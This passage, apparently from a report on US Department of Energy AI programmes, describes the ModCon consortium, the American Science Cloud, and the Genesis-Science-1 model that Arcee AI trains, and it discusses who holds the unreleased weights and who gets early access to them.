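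A separate group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium or ModCon, builds models and tools for the mission. It began with 16 teams working on subjects such as the power grid, fusion and magnets, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026). Its models are meant to run on the American Science Cloud, a network that links computers and data at twelve laboratories. ALCF describes the cloud as a way to train and deploy large models across laboratories and partner institutions. Copies of one model could therefore exist at several sites, as they did in the federated training runs. A single login system with good central logs could improve on today's arrangement, but neither description includes the permissions and logging rules for shared models.

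### A model that the department does not train

The department's first openly planned language model, Genesis-Science-1, avoids many of these problems by reversing the usual roles. Arcee AI, which announced the model with the department in the summer of 2026, finds the computing power, trains the model and prepares its release. The laboratories supply scientific data that has passed the department's release review, design tests and judge the results. Arcee will publish the weights with a technical report.

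Until then, Arcee has custody. It has experience with large models, including one with 400 billion weights, but it did not specify in its announcement who can read unfinished versions or where it will train them. A thief would gain a few months' head start on a model that will eventually be public. The laboratories' main risk is in the data they hand over, which goes through release review before Arcee receives it.

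Outsiders may also get early access to the model. The Department of Energy (2026) invites universities, companies and research groups to contribute data and tests, and promises those it selects "early evaluation access" as the system develops. Applicants must pass five reviews, one of which covers rights and the handling of their material. The invitation does not specify whether early access means sending questions to a server that Arcee controls or receiving a copy of the weights. Contributors who only sent questions would be in much the same position as users of any commercial chatbot, but those who received the weights would each hold an unreleased checkpoint on their own computers, under their own security.
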